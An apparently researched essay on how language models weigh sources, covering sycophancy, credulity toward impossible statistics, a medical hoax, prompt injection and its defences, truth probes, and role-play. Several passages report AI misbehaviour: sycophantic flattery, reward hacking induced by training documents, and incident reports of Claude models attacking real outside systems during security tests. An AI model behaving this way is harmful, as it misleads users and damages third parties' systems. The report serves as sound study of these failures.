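Suppose that raters choose an answer that agrees with the user over an equally good one that disagrees 55% of the time. The scores then differ by $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. Developers next train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The best it can do under that penalty is to give each answer $y$ a probability

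$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is its earlier probability and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the model began by agreeing half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, it will end up agreeing 88% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.05, it will agree 98% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this ideal exactly, but the formula shows how a slight preference among raters can turn into a strong habit in a model.

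Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied a large set of human comparisons in 2023 and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both the raters and the reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

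Training on human approval can't be the only cause of sycophancy. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that a large model repeated users' political views even before it was trained on human preferences. This makes sense for a model trained to predict text, since people who talk to each other online often share opinions. Developers can also train against sycophancy, and the gap between Llama and the GPT-6 models suggests that their choices matter a great deal.

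### Weighing several sources at once

A document's style may mislead a model even when no one is pressing the model to agree. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates of the same quantity. One source, an analyst, sometimes described a sensible method and sometimes added statistics that were either valid or impossible.

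For example, the analyst estimated from 2,400 customers that 75% would stay with a company, and gave a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The standard error for a share $p$ in a sample of $n$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 0.9 percentage points here, so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require about 8 million customers. A second scenario, about advertising, included a p-value (the probability of getting a result at least as extreme by chance) of 0.00003, but the lowest p-value possible under the study's design was $1/3{,}432 \approx 0.0003$. A third, about disease, included a correlation of 0.97 between two measures that were too noisy to correlate that strongly.

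When the researchers showed the claims alone and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the specific flaw in the interval at least 95% of the time. Five of the six models usually caught the flaw in the correlation, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. Hardly any caught the flaw in the p-value. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so criticism alone didn't count as catching a flaw.

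To measure how far a source pulled a model's estimate $\hat{y}$ in the conversation, the researchers used

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

where $a$ is the analyst's figure and $c$ here is the average of the others. In one conversation the others put retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%, with an impossibly narrow interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the interval was suspicious, but still leaned towards an estimate of 52% to 55%. That is 82% to 91% of the way to the analyst's figure, far beyond the 30% or so that people typically move towards an adviser.

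When the analyst disagreed with everybody else, valid statistics moved the models further toward the analyst's position than a description of the method alone did. Impossible statistics had about 74% of that additional effect, but that figure is an average across three quite different flaws. The table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence in two of the scenarios, averaged over conversations with varying amounts of disagreement. If all four sources had equal influence, the analyst's share would be 25%.

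| Model | Impossible interval caught alone | Influence with method only / valid interval / impossible interval | Impossible correlation caught alone | Influence with method only / valid correlation / impossible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60 / 72 / 60 | 96% | 74 / 75 / 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 44 / 66 / 44 | 97% | 76 / 84 / 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 35 / 48 / 43 | 84% | 51 / 62 / 68 |
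| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45 / 62 / 46 | 20% | 61 / 69 / 76 |
| Qwen 32B | 95% | 33 / 44 / 40 | 93% | 55 / 63 / 65 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 97% | 35 / 65 / 51 | 75% | 74 / 90 / 95 |

Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the impossible interval almost exactly as much weight as no statistics, which is what a careful reader would do. More troublingly, the three Claude models usually caught the impossible correlation when they saw it alone, but in conversation they gave it more weight than the valid one, presumably because a higher correlation looks like better evidence. The p-value result is weak evidence about vigilance, because the models couldn't recognise the problem even when they looked for it.

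Pradhan and Goley trained probes on the activity of the two open models, Qwen and OLMo. A probe that separated sensible methods from inappropriate jargon in one scenario also worked in the others, scoring 0.83 and 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe for valid and impossible numbers averaged 0.87 and 0.88 when the models saw a claim alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 in conversation. The scores for single claims are somewhat inflated, because they count a probe as successful even if it sorted every case the wrong way round. Even so, the signal that probes could read in single claims was nearly gone in conversation, or at least no longer in a form that simple probes could find.

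Warnings didn't solve the problem, and a general instruction to think critically had almost no effect. Telling the models to check the statistics, or giving them a checklist that named the exact flaws, made some models trust impossible figures less, but nearly always made them trust valid ones less too. One likely reason is that a model asked to look for faults finds them everywhere, as the reviews of single claims had shown. Being suspicious is also much easier than doing the arithmetic. The researchers add that training gives models little reason to do the arithmetic, because published statistics nearly always add up.

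The researchers' term "blanket skepticism" is too strong for the best models, though. With the checklist, Opus's SPI fell by 0.39 for impossible statistics and by 0.18 for valid ones. The gap between the two grew from 0.01 to 0.22, and it also widened for Sonnet and GPT-5.4. A real user, however, wouldn't know in advance which flaws to list.

People also fall for technical style. Kimmo Eriksson found in 2012 that adding a meaningless equation to a summary of research raised its rating among people with postgraduate degrees, except those trained in mathematics, science or technology. Experts miss impossible numbers too. In 2017 Nick Brown and James Heathers checked 71 psychology papers, which reviewers had presumably read, and found that about half contained at least one average that couldn't arise from the stated number of participants. Nobody has tested people on Pradhan and Goley's conversations.

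Other experiments also show that models can recognise a bad source without acting on it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, along with each source's record of accuracy, and then swapped the records. Eight models correctly identified the more reliable source at least 98% of the time. But the swap changed GPT-6 Sol's choice in every case, Claude Opus 4.7's in about a third, GPT-5.4's in 6% and Qwen3.8-27B's in none. Adding an explicit rule for weighing evidence raised the swap's effect by 39 and 47 percentage points in two Qwen models, so they were able to use the records. The task closely resembles the one Koenig and Harris gave to four-year-olds.

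*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models as agents that had to avoid scams, unsafe downloads and faulty code while another model gave them advice. On their own, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. Good advice raised this to 91%, and deliberately bad advice cut it to about 31%. At those rates, taking advice helps only if more than two-thirds of it is good. When asked to rate the advised action, the models could on average tell helpful advice from harmful. Using those ratings to decide when to follow the adviser recovered much of the lost performance. However, the study used only 24 tasks, and the bad adviser knew the right answers, which made it better at misleading the models.

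### Bixonimania and other medical tests

The bixonimania hoax combined a false claim with clear signs that somebody had made it up. The first blog post appeared on 16 March 2024. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), followed on 26 April under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep, and the second, *Bixonimania* (2024), on 6 May. Smithsonian magazine recounts that Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were already describing the condition in April. The second preprint can't have influenced those answers, and the first could have influenced only those given in the last five days of the month.

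These dates make it very unlikely that chatbots learned the word "bixonimania" in training. The training data for OpenAI's newest model that April ended in December 2023, months before anybody had written the word. Some chatbots produced the name when users asked only about blue light and discoloured eyelids, so they must have found it through web search. A chatbot asked about the name itself could have made up a description, as models do with other unfamiliar names.

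The hoax's creator, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, puts more emphasis on training data. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes planting the claim where Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages used in training, would collect it. But she says she saw the chatbots pick up the blogs immediately, which fits search much better than training. Training may well have contributed later, as companies released models trained on newer data.

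When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

Both preprints were full of jokes. Both included thanks to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, and *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* said after its main result that "this entire paper is made up". A chatbot that received only the abstract from a search engine would have missed that remark. But both abstracts defined blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red, and the second mentioned skin types Q and Z, on a scale that runs from I to VI. A model could have caught both errors by checking the abstracts against its existing knowledge.

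Doctors also cited the hoax. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) studied 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes and described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition. The paper passed peer review at the journal Cureus in November 2024. The editor withdrew it in March 2026 over three irrelevant references, including the one to a fictitious disease. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra disagreed, according to the notice, *Retraction* (2026). The preprint server withdrew the second hoax paper, credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), only on 10 April 2026, after almost two years.

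We don't know whether the doctors read the preprint or whether a chatbot suggested it to them. Because of their article, a model that repeated the claim after November 2024 could have been relying on a peer-reviewed medical journal, which people would normally consider a good source.

In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how often models accept false medical claims. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a disease or laboratory test that doesn't exist. Six models repeated or elaborated on the detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. A warning that the case might contain errors lowered the average from 66% to 44%. The study measured only how often models accepted inventions, so it doesn't show whether the warning also made them doubt real details.

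A larger study by Omar and colleagues, published in 2026, tested 20 models on false medical claims from several kinds of text. The models accepted almost half of the false recommendations inserted into hospital discharge notes, but only about 9% of health myths from Reddit. They may give more weight to a doctor's note than to an anonymous post, as most people would. But the myths were also better known, and many web pages already debunk them, so the models may have identified them as false regardless of the source.

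### When a document gives instructions

The programmer Simon Willison wrote at the end of 2024 that language models "believe anything you tell them", and doubted for that reason that they would make reliable agents. His description no longer fits every model, since the GPT-6 models kept 86% of their right answers when a user cited an invented textbook. Willison also described a separate problem, which he named prompt injection in 2022, in which a model can mistake text it should only read for an instruction it should follow.

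The problem arises because the developer's rules, the user's request and any fetched web page reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but the model has to learn from training what they mean. Ordinary database software, by contrast, can keep a command and its data in separate channels, so nothing typed into a name field can run as a command.

Someone who opens a letter saying "pay the bearer at once" knows it came in the post and not from their employer. They may believe everything in it and still not pay. Accepting a claim and obeying an instruction can also happen separately in a model, as they did for Llama in the customer-support test.

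Developers try to teach models this distinction. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's over anything in a retrieved document. The model became much better at resisting conflicting instructions, but this was a learned tendency and could still fail. Other designs put part of the separation outside the model. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a system in which one model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a second model, which can't take any actions, reads the untrusted documents. A document then can't change the plan, but it can still supply a false fact that ends up in the answer.

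## How models separate fact, belief and fiction

The sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" is true in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories and false as a description of London. Some people have believed it anyway, and so many of them wrote to Holmes that the building society with offices at that address employed a secretary to answer his post. A sentence can be true of the world, of a story or of what somebody believes, and a reader has to work out which. Pretraining text mixes all three, and training penalizes a wrong prediction equally in each.

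"Blurring fact and fiction" can therefore mean several different failures, and a model may have one without the others. For example, it may know that Sherlock Holmes is fictional but fail to acknowledge that a user thinks he was real.

### What novels contribute

Developers train models on a great deal of fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites the journalist Alex Reisner's finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books Meta used to train its LLaMA model were fiction. To see what novels add, Roland and So trained two copies of BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained one on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of popular novels.

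On Wikipedia articles that neither copy had seen, the first correctly guessed 65% of hidden words and the second 63%. This isn't surprising, since the first had read a third more Wikipedia. But even in encyclopedia articles, the second copy, which had read novels, did better on a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "him", "know", "want", "could" and "would". On unseen novels, the second copy correctly guessed 66% of the words and the first 54%, and the second's average penalty was about one bit per word lower.

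The two copies also generated different kinds of sentences. The Wikipedia copy wrote about elections, birds' nests and chart positions. About half the sentences from the other copy contained dialogue, and another quarter described what characters were thinking or doing. In one, a character interrupts another to check whether "our man died", which Roland and So read as a character updating beliefs about the story's world.

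Novels therefore seem to be a rich source of text about what people think, want and get wrong. Many plots depend on a character's mistaken belief, which an encyclopedia seldom describes at length. Roland and So didn't test whether reading novels helps a model keep track of such beliefs or makes it less accurate about the world, and BERT is tiny by current standards. Still, removing all fiction from the training data to protect a model's factual accuracy might well weaken its understanding of people.

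### Telling real things from invented ones

Sutradhar and Roger measured how well Qwen3-8B, a small open model, can tell what exists. They asked whether a thing was real or fictional, started the model's answer with "It is", and read off the probabilities of the next word. For each thing $e$ they calculated

$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

They then subtracted the average for 24 fictional things from the average for 24 real things of the same types, such as Eton College to match Hogwarts. A model that told them apart perfectly would score 1, and one that couldn't tell them apart at all would score 0.

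Before any further training, the model scored 0.992 at separating real things from famous fictional ones, and 0.938 when the fictional things were newly invented, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. The researchers then trained copies of the model on documents that each presented one false fact as true, much like the documents about cake temperatures. Across 25 such copies, the average score on newly invented things fell to 0.620. Nearly all of the drop came from treating invented things as real. The average $p(e)$ for invented things rose from 0.008 to 0.343, while the average for real things hardly changed.

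Famous fiction is probably easier to recognize as fiction because many web pages describe Hogwarts as a school in a series of books. The model learns that Hogwarts is fictional just as it learns other facts about it. No page mentions orrenite, so the model has to go by the sound of the name and by how often unfamiliar names turn out to be real. Thousands of documents that present something untrue as fact could easily shift the model's estimate of how often that happens.

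People don't always separate fact from fiction well either. In a 2008 survey of 3,000 people in Britain for the television channel UKTV Gold, 58% thought Sherlock Holmes was real and 23% thought Winston Churchill was made up. Holmes was one of the 24 famous fictional things in the model's test. The average probability for all 24 was 0.002, so his can't have been above about 0.06. The comparison is rough, because broadcasters commission such surveys for publicity and a probability isn't the same as a share of respondents, but it gives little reason to think the model did worse than the public.

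The test makes the task easy by asking outright whether something is fictional. Models quizzed on invented concepts without that hint objected much less often.

### Looking for truth inside a model

Truth probes, like those that tested Llama's implanted beliefs, work on the vector of activity $h$ that a layer produces as the model reads a statement. A typical one computes

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

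The researcher fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ on statements labelled true or false, then tests the probe on new ones. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction, and the probe measures how far the activity lies along it. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that a probe fitted to statements about one subject, such as cities, often worked on others, so it had picked up something more general than facts about that subject.

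In 2025, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues proposed an explanation for why a text predictor would contain such a direction. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so a network can predict text better if it keeps track of whether the surrounding statements are true or false. This is one way pretraining could reward sorting texts by reliability.

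Fiction causes trouble for these probes because they can only label a statement true or false. "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean" is right about the cartoon SpongeBob SquarePants, but there is no such place in the real Pacific. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third class for statements that are neither true nor false for the model. A statement $\phi$ counts as true when $P(\phi \mid K)$ reaches a set threshold, where $K$ is what the model has learned. It counts as false when $P(\text{not } \phi \mid K)$ reaches a set threshold, and as neither when the model has too little support for either. The same study found that common two-way probes don't capture a reliable direction for truth.

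Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used a three-class probe on 21 open models, with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were true, some were false, some came from well-known fiction, and some were about things with made-up names, such as a city called Norminsk in a place called Jamoates.

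In one experiment, researchers relabelled the fictional or made-up statements as true, fitted the probe again, and counted the real facts that it no longer classed as true. For the median model, these were less than 2% of the facts about cities, less than 4% of those about medicines and less than 8% of the definitions. Someone can therefore redraw the boundary of "true" inside these models to include a set of invented statements without excluding many real facts.

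The models' answers were much less stable. Dies and colleagues put 100 of the made-up statements in the context and asked the models whether a real fact was true, false or neither. For cities, the median model stopped calling about half of the real facts true. It stopped calling 27% of them true when the 100 statements came from well-known fiction, and 17% when those statements were all correct within their own stories.

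The effect is large, but it made the models doubt real things, whereas credulity usually means believing false ones. Dies and colleagues attribute it to unfamiliarity. Another possibility is that a hundred sentences about places nobody has heard of are good evidence of a test full of fakes, which would make it reasonable to hesitate over the next town on the list. People might hesitate too, but the study has no human comparison.

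### When a model plays a part

An actor playing Aristotle can say that the Sun goes round the Earth without believing it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether the same is true of models. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. For each role, they wrote false statements that the person would have accepted, such as the claim that an invisible aether carries light, and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. If role-play only made a model worse at separating true from false, a probe should rate both sets as more true.

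A prompt describing the character was enough to keep the model in character whenever it was asked who it was. The probe's readings changed little, though they shifted slightly towards rating the errors the character would have believed as true. Training on 300 answers written in character gave a similar result. On a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 its average for true ones, this training raised the score for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. These beliefs scored well above 0 even before training, presumably because the errors of past centuries sound plausible. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the model defended them only 14% of the time, and it often took the claim back while still speaking as the character.

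Deeper training changed more. Open Character Training teaches a model a written account of a character's outlook, then has it practise describing itself as that character. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in general.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe reading | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
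|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows use different statements. The 0.28 figure is for claims that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible, and the figures for claims on neutral subjects barely changed. The 0.28 is still surprising, because only 6% of this model's answers to open questions counted as misaligned. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary role-play directs a model to a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes its picture of the world.

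The researchers warn that a probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement sounds. Still, the probe's scores were weakly related to the model's behaviour. The model defended about 7% of the statements that scored one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above.

A long conversation can have a stronger effect than a prompt. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed scripted conversations to Google's Gemma 3 27B as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. Before and after, the researchers gave it yes-or-no questions with each answer filled in, and computed

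$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, \text{right answer}) - \phi(q_i, \text{wrong answer})\right]$$

where $\phi$ here is the probe's score for an answer to question $q_i$. The margin is positive when the probe ranks right answers as more factual. They had fitted the probe partly on a game of "opposite day", in which the model gives wrong answers on purpose, so that it wouldn't simply track whichever answer the user expected.

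On questions about chakras, the margin turned negative and the model's accuracy fell from 78% to zero. On general science, the margin held up and accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the reading on that subject switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

Openly fictional stories changed the readings much less than the conversations had. The readings hardly changed after the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun. They shifted somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma. Gemma evidently separates fiction from fact more easily when the text presents a story as a story than when it has been speaking the lines as itself.

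The two studies disagree about how much role-play changes a model's internal representation of what is true, and nobody has yet explained why. They used different models, and a long conversation may commit a model to a role more firmly than a description of Darwin does. Lampinen and colleagues don't think their model had changed its beliefs, since the probe readings changed with the role it was playing. They found little change in a much smaller Gemma model, so making models larger may not solve the problem. A probe's reading for "factual" can reverse in the middle of a conversation, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to use a probe as a lie detector.

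### Whether stories about AI shape its conduct

The helpful assistant is also a role that a model learns to play. Sturgeon and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Marks and others that models constantly pick the persona that best fits the context. If that is right, stories about AI could influence which persona a model picks, and a model trained on many stories of machines turning on their makers might have learned how such a machine behaves.

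Text that describes an AI can change what a model does. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of an imaginary chatbot called Pangolin that answers in German, without examples of its answers. When training included enough paraphrases of the description, the model answered in German when asked to reply as Pangolin. In 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, trained models on documents about reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. Documents claiming that Claude often does this made the behaviour more common, although none showed how to do it. Later training removed the most blatant cases.

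The most direct test is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI. The models chose bad actions in test scenarios more often after training on added documents about misbehaving AI, while added documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of bad actions from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

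None of these experiments compared a story with a factual report of the same events, so we can't tell from them how much of the effect comes from novels and films. They do make it likely that a model absorbs some expectations about AI systems from whatever text about them it is trained on. The result with good examples also suggests that adding better text may work at least as well as removing stories about robot uprisings.

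### Acknowledging what a user believes

The KaBLE benchmark, which people often cite as evidence that models blur fact and fiction, tests whether a model can keep a person's belief apart from the facts. In its best-known task, a user says "I believe that" followed by a claim, and then asks "Do I believe that?" The right answer is always yes. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on the benchmark, and *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* later tested 24. According to the later paper's abstract, GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when the claim was true and 64.4% when it was false, while DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

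James Zou, who led the work, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). You tell ChatGPT you believe that people use only 10% of their brains, then ask what fraction you believe they use. It explains that the 10% figure is a myth instead of answering 10%.

This failure is nearly the opposite of gullibility. A gullible model would accept the 10% figure, while these models reject it and, in doing so, miss what the user asked. Nature Asia reports that when asked only to judge whether statements were true or false, the newer models were right more than 91% of the time on both kinds. Still, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School told Science Media Centre Spain that an AI system should acknowledge what a user believes before correcting it.

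Models can also recognise false beliefs. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief* that newer models acknowledged false beliefs 95% of the time when the believer was a third person, such as Mary, compared with 62.6% when it was the user. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models* (2026) describes a test in which two painters act in turn, a character sees only one of them, and the model has to say which colour the character has in mind. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed, partly because they repeated the last colour mentioned. Three with about 7 billion did well, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes.

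Models still differ widely on harder tasks. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can plan and act to make someone hold a chosen belief. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 21 points below them.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, retested the "Do I believe that?" task on ten open models, including the recent Qwen 3.5 family, and varied the verb. With "believe", the models did 28 points worse when the claim was false. With "am certain" they did 49 points worse, but with "seriously doubt" they did 14 points better. Among the five largest models, accuracy fell little when the user was "80% confident" of something false, but it fell by 18 to 48 points when the user was "100% confident".

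The models' written reasoning suggests why. In 43% of a sample of answers, the models tried to check the claim. When the claim was false, those answers were right only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for answers without such an attempt. To test whether checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim instructed the models either to check the claim or not to check it.

| What the user says about a false claim | No instruction | Must check the facts | Must not check the facts |
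|---|---|---|---|
| I believe, think, suppose or am certain | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| I am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| I vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| I seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

One added instruction removed more than half of the errors in the first row, so most of them came from answering the wrong question. Even with that instruction, nearly a fifth of the answers in that row were wrong. With "vaguely remember", some of the errors are debatable, because in ordinary English you can't remember something that never happened. Nguyen and Salim also reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the false claim while it answered. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 71%, and it remained nearly as good at judging whether such claims were true. The same change did little for the other models. The researchers tested no closed models, so their results don't settle how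 GPT-6 or the latest Claude would do.

Three-year-olds make a mistake that looks similar. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy whose chocolate somebody moves while he is out. When asked where he will look for it, three-year-olds usually name the place where it really is. In 1988 Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a sweet tube that turned out to contain pencils, and many of the youngest then said they had expected pencils all along. Children stop making both errors at about age four. Models show an odder pattern, since they answer questions about Mary's beliefs well and questions about the user's beliefs badly. Post-training is a plausible cause, because developers want an assistant to correct its user's mistakes and have less reason to make it correct Mary's.

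### How people tell what they imagined from what happened

Psychologists call working out where a memory or belief came from source monitoring. In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that people do this by judging what the memory contains. Memories of real events tend to have more sights, sounds and details of time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of the effort of imagining them.

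Those clues can mislead. In 1998 Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger had volunteers perform some simple actions, such as breaking a toothpick, and imagine others. The more often people had imagined an action, the more likely they were to say later that they had done it. The ability to tell memory from imagination also varies with brain structure. In 2011 Marie Buda and colleagues found that healthy people who lack a certain fold near the front of the brain were worse at remembering whether they had seen something or only imagined it.

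A model can't search its weights for remembered sights and sounds, but it can do something closer to source monitoring for the beliefs of characters in a text. *OmniToM* (2026) asks models to label whether a character's belief came from perception, memory, testimony or imagination, and GPT-5 scored between 74 and 90 out of 100, depending on the kind of story. People know that Hogwarts is fictional because somebody told them or because the book was on the fiction shelf, not through source monitoring, and a model can learn it in much the same way.

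Children can follow pretence about two years before most of them can say where the boy will look for his chocolate. Alan Leslie had two-year-olds pretend to fill two cups with tea from an empty bottle, then turned one cup upside down. When he asked which cup was empty, they pointed to the one he had turned over, although both had been dry throughout. They could keep track of what was true in the story without believing it was real.

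The boundary is still imperfect at four and six. In 1991 Paul Harris and colleagues had children of those ages imagine a creature inside an empty box. The children agreed that it was only pretend, but some began to wonder once they were alone with the box. Children also use context to judge whether unfamiliar things are real. Jacqueline Woolley and Julia Van Reet found in 2006 that young children were more likely to think a made-up thing was real if they heard about it in a scientific setting than in a magical one. Context helps with orrenite only if it isn't misleading, but the false documents that Sutradhar and Roger used in training were written to look like factual text.

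### Taking the real for invented

People can also mistake something real for something imagined. In 1910 the psychologist Cheves Perky asked volunteers to stare at a screen and imagine objects such as a banana, while assistants secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects. The volunteers thought they had imagined the pictures.

This error can do real harm when an AI agent makes it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

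At first the models had good reason to think the systems were simulated, because the people in charge had said so. Their mistake was to give that statement more weight than what they later saw, so they took something real for fiction partly because they were credulous. Suppose that 99 in 100 such tasks are simulations, and that a model then sees something 20 times more likely in a real system than in a simulation. The odds of a simulation fall from 99:1 to about 5:1, which leaves a 17% chance that the system is real. A model could weigh the evidence correctly, conclude that a simulation is still more likely, and act recklessly by attacking, because nobody should attack a system with that much chance of belonging to a stranger.

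A mistaken belief may not be the main cause. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had acted against a real software project. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When the institute asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Either the model didn't believe what it was told about the target, or it believed it and attacked anyway.

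Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s offer a rough human comparison. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what seemed to be painful electric shocks, and some of them suspected that the shocks were fake. Gina Perry and colleagues reanalysed the records in 2020 and found that the volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse to continue. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may not show the same restraint in a situation they take to be real.

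## Whether abilities and inner workings are arranged as in people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported positive correlations among schoolchildren's marks in classics, French and mathematics, and their ability to tell musical notes apart. He attributed the pattern to a general ability, *g*. In modern sets of tests, a general factor usually accounts for a little under half of the variation in people's scores.

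In the 1940s Raymond Cattell divided general ability into fluid ability, which is reasoning about new problems, and crystallised ability, which is what somebody has already learned, such as vocabulary. The two are correlated in people, since good reasoners tend to learn more, but they change differently with age. Reasoning about new problems declines from early adulthood, while vocabulary often keeps growing into people's sixties. Reasoning and knowledge have also changed separately in language models, since newer models reason much better than older ones of the same size but store no more facts.

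Cattell's idea grew into the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges abilities in three levels. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes these as *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

### A general factor across models

Researchers have run the same analysis on models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in 12 tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) put the figure at almost 70%, although two more factors were distinguishable from chance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive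 Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

So models seem to have even more of a *g* than people do. But a factor like this can arise without any shared ability. Suppose that model $i$'s score on benchmark $j$ depends only on how much computing power went into training the model, $C_i$, plus random noise:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j C_i + e_{ij}$$

If all scores are standardized, the correlation between benchmarks $j$ and $k$ is then $\lambda_j \lambda_k$. Ilić and Gignac's tests had an average $\lambda$ of 0.81. If every test had that value, each pair would correlate at $0.81^2 \approx 0.66$, and one factor would explain 66% of the variance. That is almost exactly what they found, and the calculation doesn't require the 12 tests to draw on a common skill.

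Shoe size and vocabulary are similarly correlated among children aged 4 to 14, because older children have more of both. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing children of the same age, but the samples of models mix small old ones with huge new ones. Model scores closely follow the computing power used in pretraining. Ilić and Gignac themselves ask in their subtitle whether the factor indicates general intelligence or achievement.

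The data are also incomplete. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that developers stop running old benchmarks on new models, and that the newest benchmarks didn't exist when old models were tested. Its analysis requires a minimum of only five models for a correlation. With five models, a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.99.

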